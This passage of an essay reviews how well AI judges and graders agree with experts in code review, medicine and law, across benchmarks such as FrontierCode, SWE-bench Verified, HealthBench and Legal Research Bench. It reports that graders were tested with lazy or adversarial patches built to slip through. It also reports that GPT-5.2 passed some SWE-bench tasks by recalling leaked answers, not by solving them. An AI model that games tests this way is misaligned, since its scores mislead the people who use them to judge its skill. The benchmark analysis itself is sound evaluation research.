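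Version 2.0 has 43% more blockers and puts more weight on thoroughness. For example, a patch should fix both the bug the task describes and the same bug in a parallel part of the code. The tasks are also larger, and scores fell. Claude Opus 5.5 went from 54.6% on version 1.1 to 45.5% on version 2.0, GPT-6 Astra from 53.3% to 42.8%, and Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model, from 44.2% to 17.7%. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best result in the comparison published with Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The share of patches that clear every blocker is at least as high as these scores, since a mergeable patch can still lose points for style.

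Each task's author had to test the grader by trying to get a deliberately lazy or wrong patch accepted, and by checking whether a valid but unusual patch was wrongly rejected. Devin looked for further loopholes. The author also wrote four solutions meant to earn scores spread between 0 and 100%, and a Cognition researcher reviewed every task. Based on an analysis of agents' attempts, Lu and colleagues report that the grader's rate of false positives, or wrongly accepted patches, was 81% lower than that of SWE-Bench Pro, a successor to SWE-bench Verified.

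That is a serious effort, but the people who tested the grader had also helped to build it. It would be more convincing to ask maintainers who had never seen the rubric whether they would merge new patches, then compare their decisions with the grader's. Lu and colleagues do not report such a comparison.

*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) describes a similar benchmark of 100 tasks from 87 projects, with must-pass criteria that rule out patches a maintainer would refuse to merge. Nearly half of the tasks come with alternative, lazy and adversarial patches that the grader must classify correctly before release. This again tests the grader on examples that the benchmark's makers supplied. Claude Opus 5.5 has the highest score, 67.3%, which is well above its score on FrontierCode 2.0, but the tasks differ too much for the comparison to show which grader is stricter.

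These scores measure how well models *write* code. FrontierCode also uses models to judge code, in the table rows where an AI model reads the patch, but as in *APEX-Agents*, experts had already written the specific criteria. Without such a criterion, a model might not object to the LOG_WARNING() patch, since Opus 4.8 tends to write the code that way itself. The first version of FrontierCode had 150 tasks, so at 40 hours each, its rubrics and tests took experts at least 6,000 hours. Cognition evidently didn't think a model could set the standards by itself.

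### When the expert's test is the mistake

METR found that maintainers would refuse some patches that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI found that some tests in the benchmark reject correct patches, even though three engineers had independently checked each problem before it was included.

OpenAI's audit, published in February 2026, covered 138 of the 500 problems. The company chose them because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. The reviewers found material faults in the tests or the description of 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%).

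In 49 cases, the tests required details that a correct patch didn't need. One issue from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, is a request for diagrams to show certain type information. The tests import a function called get_annotation, which the issue never mentions, so a working patch that uses a different function name fails as soon as the tests load. In another 26 cases, the tests required work that the task description didn't mention. A task from sympy, a mathematics library, describes one bug in a function, but its tests cover three because the original programmer had fixed all three at once. The remaining 7 problems had other faults.

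The original programmers wrote their tests to check one particular change, usually after a long discussion with colleagues, but the benchmark used those tests to grade any possible solution. An expert's judgment can make a poor label even if it was good for its original purpose, so the problems with the tests don't necessarily mean the programmers were careless.

OpenAI picked problems that a model kept failing, so the 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. At least 16% of the 500 problems are faulty, since the audit found 82 and left out the other 362. METR's figures look more favourable to the tests. Its maintainers reviewed a small set of patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid patch. The two results are compatible because a test can be too strict in general even when the particular patch under review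 is wrong, and because with only 27 issues the true rate could be as high as 19%.

Faulty tests also give an advantage to models that have seen the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, requires a parameter, edit_only, that the description doesn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from Django's later release notes. Neither a maintainer reading the patch nor the company training the model can judge its skill from this result.

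OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. It then audited SWE-Bench Pro, estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken, and withdrew its recommendation. The best pass rate on the benchmark had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3% must be passing at least a third of the broken ones, perhaps because some tests check too little. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that every leaderboard should publish an audit trail that includes the hidden requirements in its tests, checks for leaked answers and a separate score on any cleaner subset of tasks. Buyers of test-based training data would have good reason to ask for the same.

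### Models as reviewers

A model reviewing code can often run it to check whether a suspected bug is real, an advantage it lacks when reviewing a diagnosis. Work on AI reviewers therefore began with finding bugs. McAleese and colleagues, whose critic models found errors in ChatGPT's training data, trained their main model, CriticGPT, on code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written and described each bug as a reviewer would. Because the team knew where these bugs were, it could count how many a reviewer caught. CriticGPT caught more than contractors paid to review code, but it also reported more problems that didn't exist. Contractors who worked with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as the model did alone, with fewer false alarms.

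By 2024, a model could beat contract reviewers at finding planted bugs. That is a narrower skill than a maintainer's, because a planted bug has a known answer and the reviewers were not responsible for the future of the code.

There are also signs that AI review can now catch problems that maintainers miss. In 80% of FrontierCode 2.0 tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project originally merged, and Cognition says that human and automated review often uncovered subtle edge cases in the merged versions. One of its agents also found a security vulnerability in a project's existing code, which the company reported to the maintainers after a person had checked it. One confirmed catch doesn't show how many bugs the agents missed or how many false alarms people had to dismiss. If merged code often has flaws, METR's maintainers may have been right to reject some of the human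 patches.

The audit of SWE-Bench Pro allows a more systematic comparison, although its reviewers judged benchmark tasks and their tests, not patches alone. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. Agents based on Codex, OpenAI's coding system, then investigated each one several times. They could run the tests, read the surrounding code and study failed attempts, and a researcher made the final decision from their summaries. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each task. The agents and the researcher classed 200 tasks as broken, and the engineers classed 249 as broken.

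OpenAI doesn't report how often the two reviews reached the same verdict, but they could have agreed on at most 237 of the 286 tasks, or 83%. That would require the 249 tasks the engineers classed as broken to include all 200 that the other review did. Even then, kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be only about 0.51, because two reviews that each class most tasks as broken will often agree by chance.

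The largest difference concerned tests that check too little. This was the engineers' most common label for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent-led review. To find this fault, a reviewer has to notice that a check is missing. FrontierCode's thoroughness criteria similarly require a patch's author to notice a second copy of a bug when the task doesn't mention that copy. Models are plausibly worse at noticing omissions than at spotting errors in what is written, but two such different exercises can't establish a pattern.

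Even the 83% is an imperfect measure of how well AI agrees with experts, because a researcher made the final decisions on the AI side. The engineers formed their own view first, but they could consult the AI pipeline's analysis before assigning labels, which probably raised agreement. Neither side examined the 445 tasks that the filter let through, so any faults in those tasks don't count against either review.

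### Why the agreement gap is still unknown

None of these studies measures the agreement gap for code review. METR roughly estimates how consistent maintainers are with each other, but its study has no AI judge. OpenAI roughly compares AI-assisted review with engineers, but doesn't report how often its five engineers agreed with each other. METR's 68% and the 83% from OpenAI's audit can't be used to calculate the gap because they come from different items.

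AI feedback may well already match human feedback on bugs that show up when the code runs, at least when the humans are hired reviewers. CriticGPT did better than hired reviewers on planted bugs in 2024, and models have become far more capable since. There is no good basis for estimating whether AI feedback also matches expert feedback on the decision to merge.

The share of AI review comments that developers accept doesn't show how close AI review is to expert review. Developers sometimes make a harmless change just to finish the review, and the share doesn't account for bugs the model missed. A proper study would have several maintainers of one project independently decide whether to merge the same few hundred AI-written patches. A model would judge the same patches with access to the project's code but without a rubric written for the task. METR's study included two maintainers of the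 same project, scikit-learn, but it divided the patches between them to share out the work, so it couldn't measure how often they would have agreed.

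## How close is AI feedback to clinicians' judgment?

Unlike the studies of code review, several medical studies measure both halves of the agreement gap.

Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) provide an early baseline in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*. They gave ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists 25 questions from each group's own field and asked them to choose the better of two AI-written answers to each question. GPT-4 judged the same pairs twice, once with an ordinary prompt and once with instructions to act as an expert. Ten lay users per field also took part.

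| Agreement on the better answer | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Experts with each other | 75% | 72% |
| Experts with the judge | 64% | 60% |
| Experts with the judge acting as an expert | 68% | 64% |
| Lay users with the judge | 80% | 80% |
| Lay users with the judge acting as an expert | 76% | 76% |

At best, the agreement gap was 7 points in dietetics and 8 in mental health. The true gap may have been wider. Every figure for the judge is a multiple of 4%, as it would be if the judge were scored once on each of 25 questions. This suggests the researchers compared the judge with each group's pooled choice, which is easier to agree with than one person's. If so, acting as an expert increased the judge's agreement by only one question in each field.

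GPT-4's 80% agreement with lay users suggests that its disagreements with the experts were not just random errors, since those would have lowered its agreement with lay users too. GPT-4 seems to have shared lay readers' preferences. Its written reasons often described the more detailed answer as clearer, while the experts wanted short, well-organised advice that a client could absorb. It also didn't flag content that the experts considered harmful, such as an answer that gave a probable diagnosis from a couple of vague symptoms. Szymanski and colleagues suspect that this is because companies train their models mostly on lay people's preferences, which is plausible, but they didn't test it. They also don't report how often lay users agreed with each other, so we can't tell whether GPT-4 had reached crossover even with lay users.

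### A median of 83%

The broadest recent picture comes from *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, May 2026), a review of 134 studies. In 13 studies that report simple agreement between AI judges and experts, it ranges from 66% to 96%, with a median of 83%. In ten that report Cohen's kappa, it ranges from 0.59 to 0.88, with a median of 0.78. Correlations vary more, from 0.40 to 0.94, with a median of 0.69.

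The two medians, 83% and 0.78, come from different sets of studies, so comparing them doesn't show how much of the agreement is due to chance. One of the studies reports both statistics for the same data, which included personalised discharge summaries. Its judge agreed with experts 80% of the time and had a kappa of 0.59, so chance alone would have produced agreement on about half the items.

The task seems to matter at least as much as the model. A panel of four fairly small or old models reached 96% when scoring multiple-choice questions based on clinical guidelines. GPT-5.2, a much more capable model, reached 66% when sorting matches between biomedical terms into four categories. Small changes to a task can also have a large effect. When Claude Opus 4.6 checked medical concepts, its agreement with people fell from a kappa of 0.78 to 0.24 after the researchers altered the concepts.

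Li and colleagues don't compare these figures with the experts' agreement with each other, so their review can't be used to estimate the typical gap between the two. They do point out that agreement depends heavily on the reference standard. In one study, a judge's agreement with experts fell from 83% to 51% when the standard changed from "at least one expert" to "the majority of experts".

That study is Chen, Wen and Zulkernine (2025), *A Multiagent Summarization and Auto-Evaluation Framework for Medical Text*. Four medical experts and GPT-4 Turbo compared 246 pairs of summaries of patients' questions, medical answers and online consultations. They could choose either summary or call a tie.

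Matching at least one of four experts is easy when they disagree, and all four gave the same verdict on only 19% of the pairs. On the rest, the experts were split between at least two of the three possible verdicts, so a judge choosing at random would have matched at least one expert on about 60% of all pairs or more. GPT-4's 51% agreement with the experts' combined verdict is also less impressive than it seems. That verdict was a tie for 48% of the pairs, so a judge that called every pair a tie would have done almost as well.

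Chen and colleagues also made a fairer comparison by leaving out one expert at a time and using the majority view of the other three as the standard. The expert left out matched that standard 45% of the time on average and GPT-4 matched it 47%, which technically counts as crossover. But the experts' average kappa was between 0.04 and 0.24, depending on the dataset, so they agreed only slightly more than chance would predict. Matching them is therefore weak evidence that GPT-4 can recognise a good summary. On the three simpler datasets, GPT-4 again agreed more with people who had no medical training (64%) than with the experts (51%).

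### How HealthBench checks its grader

OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) grades each reply against specific criteria instead of asking which answer is better. It contains 5,000 health conversations and 48,562 criteria written by physicians, according to *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026). The 262 physicians who took part wrote criteria for particular conversations and assigned points to each criterion, positive for something a good reply should contain and negative for an error or a danger. GPT-4.1 reads the conversation, the reply and one criterion, and decides whether the reply meets it. The reply's score is the points it earns divided by the maximum possible.

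OpenAI then asked physicians to do the grader's job. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) describes the resulting 60,896 verdicts, which 186 physicians gave on 29,511 cases. Each case paired one reply with one criterion, and most cases got two verdicts. The physicians marked the criterion as met 77% of the time, and they disagreed with each other on 22.5% of the cases.

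Because "met" is so common, OpenAI measured agreement with macro-F1, the average of a score for "met" and a score for "not met". Each score is twice the number of cases where both raters gave that verdict, divided by the total number of times the two raters gave it. A grader that always answered "met" would agree with physicians 77% of the time, but its macro-F1 would be only 0.44, the average of 0.87 for "met" and zero for "not met".

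GPT-4.1's macro-F1 was 0.709. If two physicians each mark 77% of criteria as met and disagree on 22.5%, their macro-F1 is about 0.68 and their kappa about 0.36. GPT-4.1 was therefore roughly level with a typical physician. OpenAI reached the same conclusion, reporting that the model's agreement with physicians and physicians' agreement with each other both ranged from 55% to 75%.

This check covered only 34 general criteria that physicians had agreed on. The tens of thousands of criteria written for single conversations are more specific, which might make them easier or harder to apply.

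Borgohain and Mariathas also looked for why the physicians disagreed. Differences in strictness explained little, since the physician's identity accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. Genuine medical uncertainty had no detectable effect. Missing context or ambiguous wording in the conversation more than doubled the odds of a split, but explained only about 3% of the variation. Better-written test conversations might therefore help physicians agree more often. A judge that now agrees with physicians as often as they agree with each other would then fall behind unless its agreement with them also rose.

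### Newer judges on the same task

More capable models have not clearly outperformed GPT-4.1 as judges. *MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026) compared five models on 6,853 HealthBench cases to find a judge for testing a medical assistant for nurse-midwives in Zanzibar. The table shows how often each model matched the physicians in cases where the physicians agreed with each other. The last column, which gives equal weight to the two kinds of case, is calculated from Ren's figures.

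| Judge | All cases | Criterion met | Criterion not met | Equal weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "met" | 85.2% | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 88.7% | 96.3% | 44.6% | 70% |
| Nemotron 253B | 87.4% | 92.9% | 55.3% | 74% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 81.6% | 84.0% | 67.9% | 76% |
| GPT-5 mini | 79.1% | 80.7% | 69.5% | 75% |
| GPT-5 | 71.8% | 70.1% | 81.9% | 76% |

GPT-5 ranks last on simple agreement, 13 points behind a rule that requires no reading. It ties for first when met and unmet criteria are weighted equally, because it detects far more of the failures. Its strictness would still cause problems in training, because it would mark about 38 of every 100 criteria as unmet and the physicians would agree with only 12 of those verdicts. Some of the other 26 may be real faults that the physicians overlooked, but there is no way to tell which from their labels.

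In *JHealthBench-L* (November 2026), Hisada, Orimo and colleagues tested nine set-ups of more recent models as judges on 77 HealthBench conversations they had adapted for Japan. Two physicians applied the criteria to a reply, and a group led by physicians settled their disagreements. The judges' macro-F1 against the settled verdicts ranged from 0.795 for GPT-6.1 Sol to 0.851 for Qwen3.8-27B, a small open-weight model. The physicians' macro-F1 with each other was lower, at 0.756.

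Settled verdicts are easier to match than a single colleague's, which may explain why all nine judges appear to have overtaken the physicians. Hisada and colleagues note that settling the disagreements removed differences in how individual physicians read the criteria. The physicians' kappa with each other was 0.51, while the best judge's kappa with the settled verdicts was 0.70. If the settled verdicts were free of error and the physicians' own errors were independent, a physician would have a kappa of about √0.51, or 0.71, with them. The best judge may therefore be no better than a typical physician. Together with GPT-4.1's result, this puts AI very close to crossover at applying a physician's rubric, but doesn't show that AI has passed that point.

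*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) has a better design for answering the question. Three senior physicians who did not write the rubrics assess each reply, and a fourth resolves disagreements. The benchmark's team also scores each of the three against the other two. But the pass mark is generous, because the AI judge only has to reach the lower quartile of the three physicians' scores and could therefore pass while doing worse than two of them.

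### The criteria still carry the expertise

A judge can apply a rubric faithfully and still give a bad assessment. Hisada and colleagues show this with a conversation about acute chest pain, originally written for Brazil. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly told the Japanese user to call 119 for an ambulance. The reply scored 0.51 under a plain translation of the rubric, which required Brazilian emergency numbers, and 0.84 under a rubric adapted for Japan. None of the 54 replies by 18 models met the translated criterion on emergency calls, while 48 met the adapted one.

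Some of HealthBench's original criteria were also faulty, and even a grader that applied them perfectly would reproduce their mistakes. One criterion deducted 8 points for giving desirable first-aid instructions, and one rubric both awarded 7 points and deducted 10 for stopping the same medication. The contradictions probably arose because several physicians contributed criteria without reconciling them.

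Models are becoming useful for writing criteria too. GPT-5.5 drafted the Japanese adaptations with sources attached, and specialists chose between the draft, the plain translation and a rewrite of their own. They rewrote only 4.4% of the criteria from scratch. Two other physicians, who didn't know where each criterion came from, then raised problems with 5.0% of the adopted AI drafts and 6.7% of the specialists' rewrites. This comparison favors the drafts, because specialists had already filtered them and the rewrites were presumably the harder cases. The results are still good evidence that a model can adapt a clinical rubric under supervision, but weaker evidence that it can decide what a rubric should contain, since HealthBench's physicians had already done that.

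Hisada and colleagues also conclude that changing point weights and removing bad criteria still depended on physicians. Their set-up partly guaranteed that result, because they told GPT-5.5 not to change the weights and gave it no option to delete criteria.

### False statements and missing ones in clinical summaries

Grading a summary of a patient's record involves checking that it is accurate and that nothing important is missing. AI judges do well at checking accuracy when the task is broken into small steps. Li and colleagues describe a system that splits an account of a hospital stay into single statements and compares each with the patient's record. It agreed with clinicians on 89% of 13,290 statements.

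Judges that read the summary as a whole are less dependable. Chen and colleagues report that their system detected factual errors in summaries of patients' questions with a sensitivity of 65%, but that figure averages its results on summaries with errors and summaries without them. Their other figures imply that the system found 3 of the 10 summaries with errors and raised no false alarms. Among summaries of consultations, it found 2 of the 3 with errors. Its accuracy was still 93% and 98% respectively, because most summaries had no errors. In another study covered by Li and colleagues, judges were poor at detecting invented facts, redundancy and incoherence, and sometimes tracked experts' scores less closely than BERTScore did, an older program that measures similarity between texts.

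MedHELM, a benchmark of medical tasks by Bedi and colleagues, gives a more favourable result. Borgohain and Mariathas cite its finding that a jury of AI judges reached an intraclass correlation of 0.47 with clinicians, compared with 0.43 between clinicians. Both figures are low, since this statistic is 1 when raters give identical scores and near 0 when their scores are unrelated. A jury also pools several models' scores, which removes some of their noise, so its lead of 0.04 doesn't establish that any single AI judge agrees with clinicians as well as they agree with each other.

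Omissions are harder to catch than false statements because there is no text to check. A rubric helps by naming the missing item in advance. "Tells the patient to stop taking ibuprofen before surgery" is easy to apply as a criterion, but somebody first has to realise that the reply ought to mention it. Even with a rubric, the judges that Ren tested caught only 45% to 82% of unmet criteria. For judging without a rubric, the best evidence is still the written reasons that Szymanski and colleagues collected, in which dietitians and psychologists pointed out missing essentials that GPT-4 had overlooked. Current models would surely notice more than GPT-4, which is now old. But nobody in these studies counted how many omissions a judge and a clinician each find unaided, so the agreement gap for this task can't be calculated from them.

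### Weighing risk

Clinicians often agree on what a reply contains but disagree on how dangerous it is. In HealthBench, physicians disagreed on 25.8% of cases about emergency referrals and 19.2% of cases about how well a reply expressed uncertainty. Relatively few researchers have tested judges on such questions. Of the 54 studies of clinical decision support that Li and colleagues reviewed, 19 concern diagnosis and screening, and only five concern safety and quality. One judge in the review sorted errors in medical text into four levels of risk and agreed with experts at a kappa of 0.67.

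The most detailed comparison concerns emotional support. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) worked with a clinical psychologist to define nine behaviours, grouped by whether a reply soothes the user, reframes the situation or endorses the user's view of it. The risk of endorsement can be hard to notice. If somebody writes that a friend's silence proves she never cared, a warm reply that agrees may feel supportive while making the distress worse.

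Two raters from a university counselling programme and two AI judges, Qwen3.8-Max and Claude Sonnet 5, scored 60 replies written by GPT-5.6. Chi and colleagues compared the judges with the average of the two raters, which they warn favours the judges. To allow for this, the third column below shows an estimate of how well another trained rater would have matched that average.

| Behaviour | Raters with each other (kappa) | Estimate for another rater against their average | Qwen against their average | Claude against their average |
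|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soothe | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| Reframe | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Endorse | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.65 |

After this adjustment, the judges are clearly behind on soothing, slightly behind on reframing and ahead on endorsement. The lead on endorsement is the least certain of these results, because the raters' true kappa there could plausibly be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.64. Endorsement is also where the trained raters agreed least. The judges may have applied the definition more consistently than two people did, without being better at telling harmful agreement from harmless agreement.

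More encouragingly, Chi and colleagues' judges agreed more with trained raters than with lay people about endorsement, whereas in 2024 GPT-4 had agreed more with lay users than with experts. The judges' kappa on endorsement was 0.63 and 0.65 with the trained raters, but only 0.40 and 0.34 with 94 lay participants. The lay participants missed 12 of the 30 instances of endorsement that both trained raters had identified. They also rated replies in the style of a friend and of a therapist as about equally helpful, although the friend-style replies contained more endorsement and less reframing. Newer models probably account for some of the change since 2024, but the task was also different. Szymanski and colleagues asked GPT-4 which answer was better overall, without criteria for deciding, while Chi and colleagues gave their judges detailed definitions based on clinical theory.

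### What happens to the patient

All of these studies use clinicians' opinions of a text as the standard. A HealthBench case consists of a conversation, a reply, a criterion and a verdict, with no follow-up. Chi and colleagues measured whether replies endorsed people's views, but not whether anyone felt worse afterwards. Li and colleagues note that most of the evidence on judges in healthcare is retrospective, drawn from archived cases and benchmarks.

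Clinicians' opinions are an imperfect guide to outcomes, so an AI judge could match them perfectly and share their mistakes. To test whether AI judges or clinicians assess advice better, researchers could have both score the same advice before the patient's outcome is known, then compare how well the scores predict missed diagnoses, readmissions and other harm. This would take many patients, because bad outcomes sometimes follow good advice and dangerous advice often does no harm. Li and colleagues suggest a practical first step, in which a judge scores real cases in "silent mode", with its scores hidden from clinicians so that they don't affect care.

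## How close is AI feedback to lawyers' judgment?

*Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) puts 413 questions to AI research agents. One is whether a Virginia haulage firm was allowed to stop making lease payments on two refrigerated trailers. The firm picked out the trailers, and a finance company bought them from the manufacturer and leased them to the firm for five years. Both compressors failed four months after delivery, and the manufacturer went bankrupt before repairing them. The lease makes the payments "absolute and unconditional".

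A lawyer reviewing the answer would first check that the statutes and court decisions it cites exist, are still good law and support the claims they're cited for. The reasoning also has to be sound, including on whether the cited rule covers this kind of lease. Finally, the advice has to suit the client. A Virginia firm needs Virginia's version of the law, and a firm that has already missed payments needs to know whether to resume them.

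### Does the source support the claim?

A program can check that a link works, that a case is in a database and that the case contains the quoted words. Drozdov and colleagues mark an answer wrong if any cited link is invalid or leads to something other than the authority claimed. In 4.3% of the agents' attempts, the answer met every criterion in the lawyers' rubric and failed only because of this check. On the trailer question, Kimi K2.6 met all the criteria but cited no authority.

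In *SoK*, a review of how people and machines grade legal answers, Nagl (2026) points out that a matching quotation proves little. A writer may state a rule only to reject it, and when an argument is missing, there is no passage to look up. Someone still has to read the source and decide whether it supports the claim.

Two studies tested older models on parts of that task. *LLM-as-a-Judge* (Pradhan, Ortan and colleagues, 2025) evaluated two Bloomberg Law systems that search for legal documents and summarise what they find, using 117 queries from users such as attorneys and law librarians. One system used keyword search and an open-weight model, and the other used an improved search and GPT-4. Human raters and six AI judges scored the retrieved passages from 1 to 4 for relevance. GPT-4o, the best judge, gave the same score as people 56% of the time. Corrected for chance, its agreement with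 them was 0.35 by Cohen's kappa and 0.78 by one version of Gwet's AC2.

Part of that range comes from how the measures count near misses. Plain kappa counts a 3 in place of a 4 as a complete miss, while this version of AC2 gives it most of the credit. Llama 2 70B matched the human score only 26% of the time but ranked passages almost as well as GPT-4o (rank correlations of 0.68 and 0.73). It would therefore be a reasonable choice for ordering search results, though a poor one for setting a pass mark.

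Pradhan and colleagues recommend the agreement statistic AC2 when most labels are the same, because that imbalance can lower kappa and Krippendorff's alpha. But where invented facts are rare, an AI judge that never reports one can still score well on AC2, so a lawyer would also want to know how many the judge caught. The published comparison of judges covers only search relevance and leaves out the human raters' agreement with each other, so the gap between AI-human and human-human agreement is unknown.

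In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques for Explaining ECtHR Case Outcome*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) used a small classifier to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation, and two techniques to extract the passages behind each prediction. For ten cases, a legal expert judged whether the passages supported a finding of violation and whether they were sufficient for one. The expert answered no to both questions in nine cases for one technique and in seven for the other. Many of the passages were fragments such as "stated that, based". The title refers to disagreement with these extracts, not with AI judges.

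The expert also assessed passages that another lawyer had chosen from the same cases, which made 30 documents in all. Three AI judges assessed all 30. The best result was on sufficiency, where Llama 3.1 70B had a kappa of 0.40 with the expert. That is usually called fair agreement, though the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.71. Showing Llama examples of the expert's judgments lowered its kappa to 0.30. The AI judges also often disagreed with each other. They were fairly small open-weight models from 2024, so the study doesn't show how closely frontier models would agree with the expert. It also didn't measure how often a second expert would have agreed with the first.

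### Applying a lawyer's criteria

AI judges do much better when a lawyer has already written down what to look for. In *PRBench*, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) made one of the few like-for-like comparisons of AI and expert judgments. Their employer, Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI companies, had 182 professionals write law and finance questions based on their own work, with 10 to 30 criteria for judging answers to each. For 101 of these questions, two experts and three AI judges decided whether answers by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 met each criterion.

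| Rater | Average kappa with an expert | Average macro-F1 with an expert |
|---|---|---|
| The other expert | 0.589 | 0.813 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.605 | 0.802 |
| o4-mini | 0.603 | 0.801 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.535 | 0.765 |

The two better AI judges scored slightly above the experts on kappa and slightly below them on macro-F1, so the gap was about zero. Neither was a top model even in 2025. The figures combine law and finance, though, and the lawyers may have agreed with each other more or less than the finance experts did.

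Drozdov and colleagues tested newer AI judges on law alone. Three attorneys and three models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6) each gave 341 verdicts on whether an answer met a criterion. The models matched the attorneys' majority verdict 86.5% to 87.4% of the time, while the attorneys matched each other 83.4% of the time. As Nagl notes, these rates aren't directly comparable, and the majority standard favours the models.

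The published figures allow a rough correction. If pairs of attorneys agreed 83.4% of the time, all three must have agreed on about 75% of the items and split two to one on the rest. (The paper's results table describes the 83.4% as agreement between pairs, though its text describes it as agreement with the majority.) On a split item, a judge that sides with the majority still disagrees with one of the three attorneys. GPT-5.4 agreed with individual attorneys between 79% and 87.5% of the time, depending on how many of its errors were on split items, so it was somewhere between four points behind a fellow attorney and four points ahead.

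*Legal Research Bench* passes an answer only if it meets every criterion, so small errors on individual criteria can add up. On 45 whole answers, GPT-5.4 agreed with the majority's pass-or-fail verdict 86.7% of the time, compared with 87.9% for the attorneys. The model was slightly behind even with the easier standard, but the difference means little with only 45 answers.

The AI judge in *PLawBench* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese legal practice, may agree with the experts at least as well as another expert would, although the reported correlations seem at first to show a larger gap. According to Nagl, the judge's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.72 to 0.86, depending on the type of task, while each expert's scores correlated with the average of the three experts at 0.84 to 0.88. That average may include the expert's own score, which would raise the correlation. If it does, a correlation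 of 0.86 implies that two experts correlate at only about 0.61, and an expert outside the three would correlate with the average at about 0.71, level with the judge or below it.

### Grading law exams

Exams are the best-studied kind of legal writing because law schools already have questions, model answers and experienced markers. For *LEXam* (2025), a benchmark built from Swiss law exams, three legal experts graded 50 AI-written answers. Their scores correlated with one another at 0.70, with a weighted kappa of 0.49. The alternative annotator test then compared the experts with a group of AI judges that had the professor's reference answer. It left out one expert at a time and checked whether that expert's score or the AI score was closer to the average of the other two, with no allowance for AI being cheaper. The AI score was closer in 107 of 150 comparisons (71%).

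That win rate is suspiciously high. If the experts' errors are independent, equally large and normally distributed, even a judge that always knew the true mark would win only about 70% of these comparisons, because the average of two experts contains errors too. The AI judges may be that accurate, but a simpler explanation is that the experts differed in how harshly they marked. Their weighted kappa is well below their correlation, which suggests such differences. A judge of middling severity would often beat a harsh or lenient expert without understanding the law any better.

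Pooling several models also helps. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German public-law exams, cites a study in which pooling three models raised agreement with expert marks by up to 0.15 over the best single model. Pooling also made human grades more reliable when 17 US law professors graded the same essays in 1968. One professor's grades had a reliability of 0.58, and the average of all 17 had a reliability of 0.96.

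Other exam studies mostly put judges close to human markers:

- For BenGER, a set of German case solutions, Nagl reports that the judge correlated at 0.76 with the average of three reviewers. A single reviewer's reliability was 0.63, which implies that a fourth reviewer would have reached about 0.73.
- *GreekBarBench* (2025) had two licensed lawyers grade AI answers to the Greek bar exam, with an alpha of 0.74 between them. On a measure of how similarly two graders rank AI systems, they scored 0.85 with each other, and the judge scored 0.86 with their combined marks.
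- On four US law school finals, GPT-5's grades correlated with the professor's at 0.78 to 0.93 when it had the professor's rubric. Only one question had a second human grading. The two human gradings were closer to each other than to GPT-5's, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. A review of the largest discrepancies found mistakes by the professor as well as by the model.

A Polish study that Nagl describes had a much worse result. AI models wrote three judgments for the exam that qualifies members of the public procurement appeals board. An AI judge with the official criteria and the correct legal analysis gave them 85 to 90 points out of 100. The examining committee gave them 8 to 37 and failed all three for fundamental errors. Three judgments are too few to show how common this is, but a judge that adds up points could plausibly make this mistake, whereas a human examiner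 can decide that one error outweighs everything the writer got right.

### Choosing the better draft without a rubric

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing unaided judgment. It used 30 law-firm tasks, including finding the contract clauses that a change of control would trigger. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote drafts after being told to make them excellent, good or intermediate. Fifty-one practising lawyers and several AI judges then chose between drafts written to different levels, without using criteria.

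| Who chose | Chose the draft meant to be better |
|---|---|
| Lawyers | 67% |
| GPT-5.4 | 60% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 70% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89% |
| A rule that always picks the longer draft | 99% |

The last row makes the others hard to interpret. Yang and colleagues had some of the lawyers judge 300 pairs again, after replacing the weaker draft in each pair with a new one that was longer than the excellent draft. The lawyers' preference for the excellent draft fell from 70% to 44%. Longer legal work is often more thorough, so preferring it isn't necessarily a bias. But Yang and colleagues didn't test AI judges on the new pairs, so Opus 4.8's 89% could reflect better judgment of legal work or just a stronger preference for length.

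Two lawyers comparing the same quality levels on the same task made the same choice only 55% of the time. But they had usually read different drafts. Only three identical pairs were judged by more than one lawyer, so the agreement gap for these choices can't be calculated. When lawyers scored identical drafts using a rubric, their agreement was moderate (0.44).

Even less evidence exists on written comments. Nagl cites a 2024 study in which German law students tended to prefer a tutor's feedback to a model's, but a student's preference is weak evidence that the feedback was right.

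### Why the record is thin

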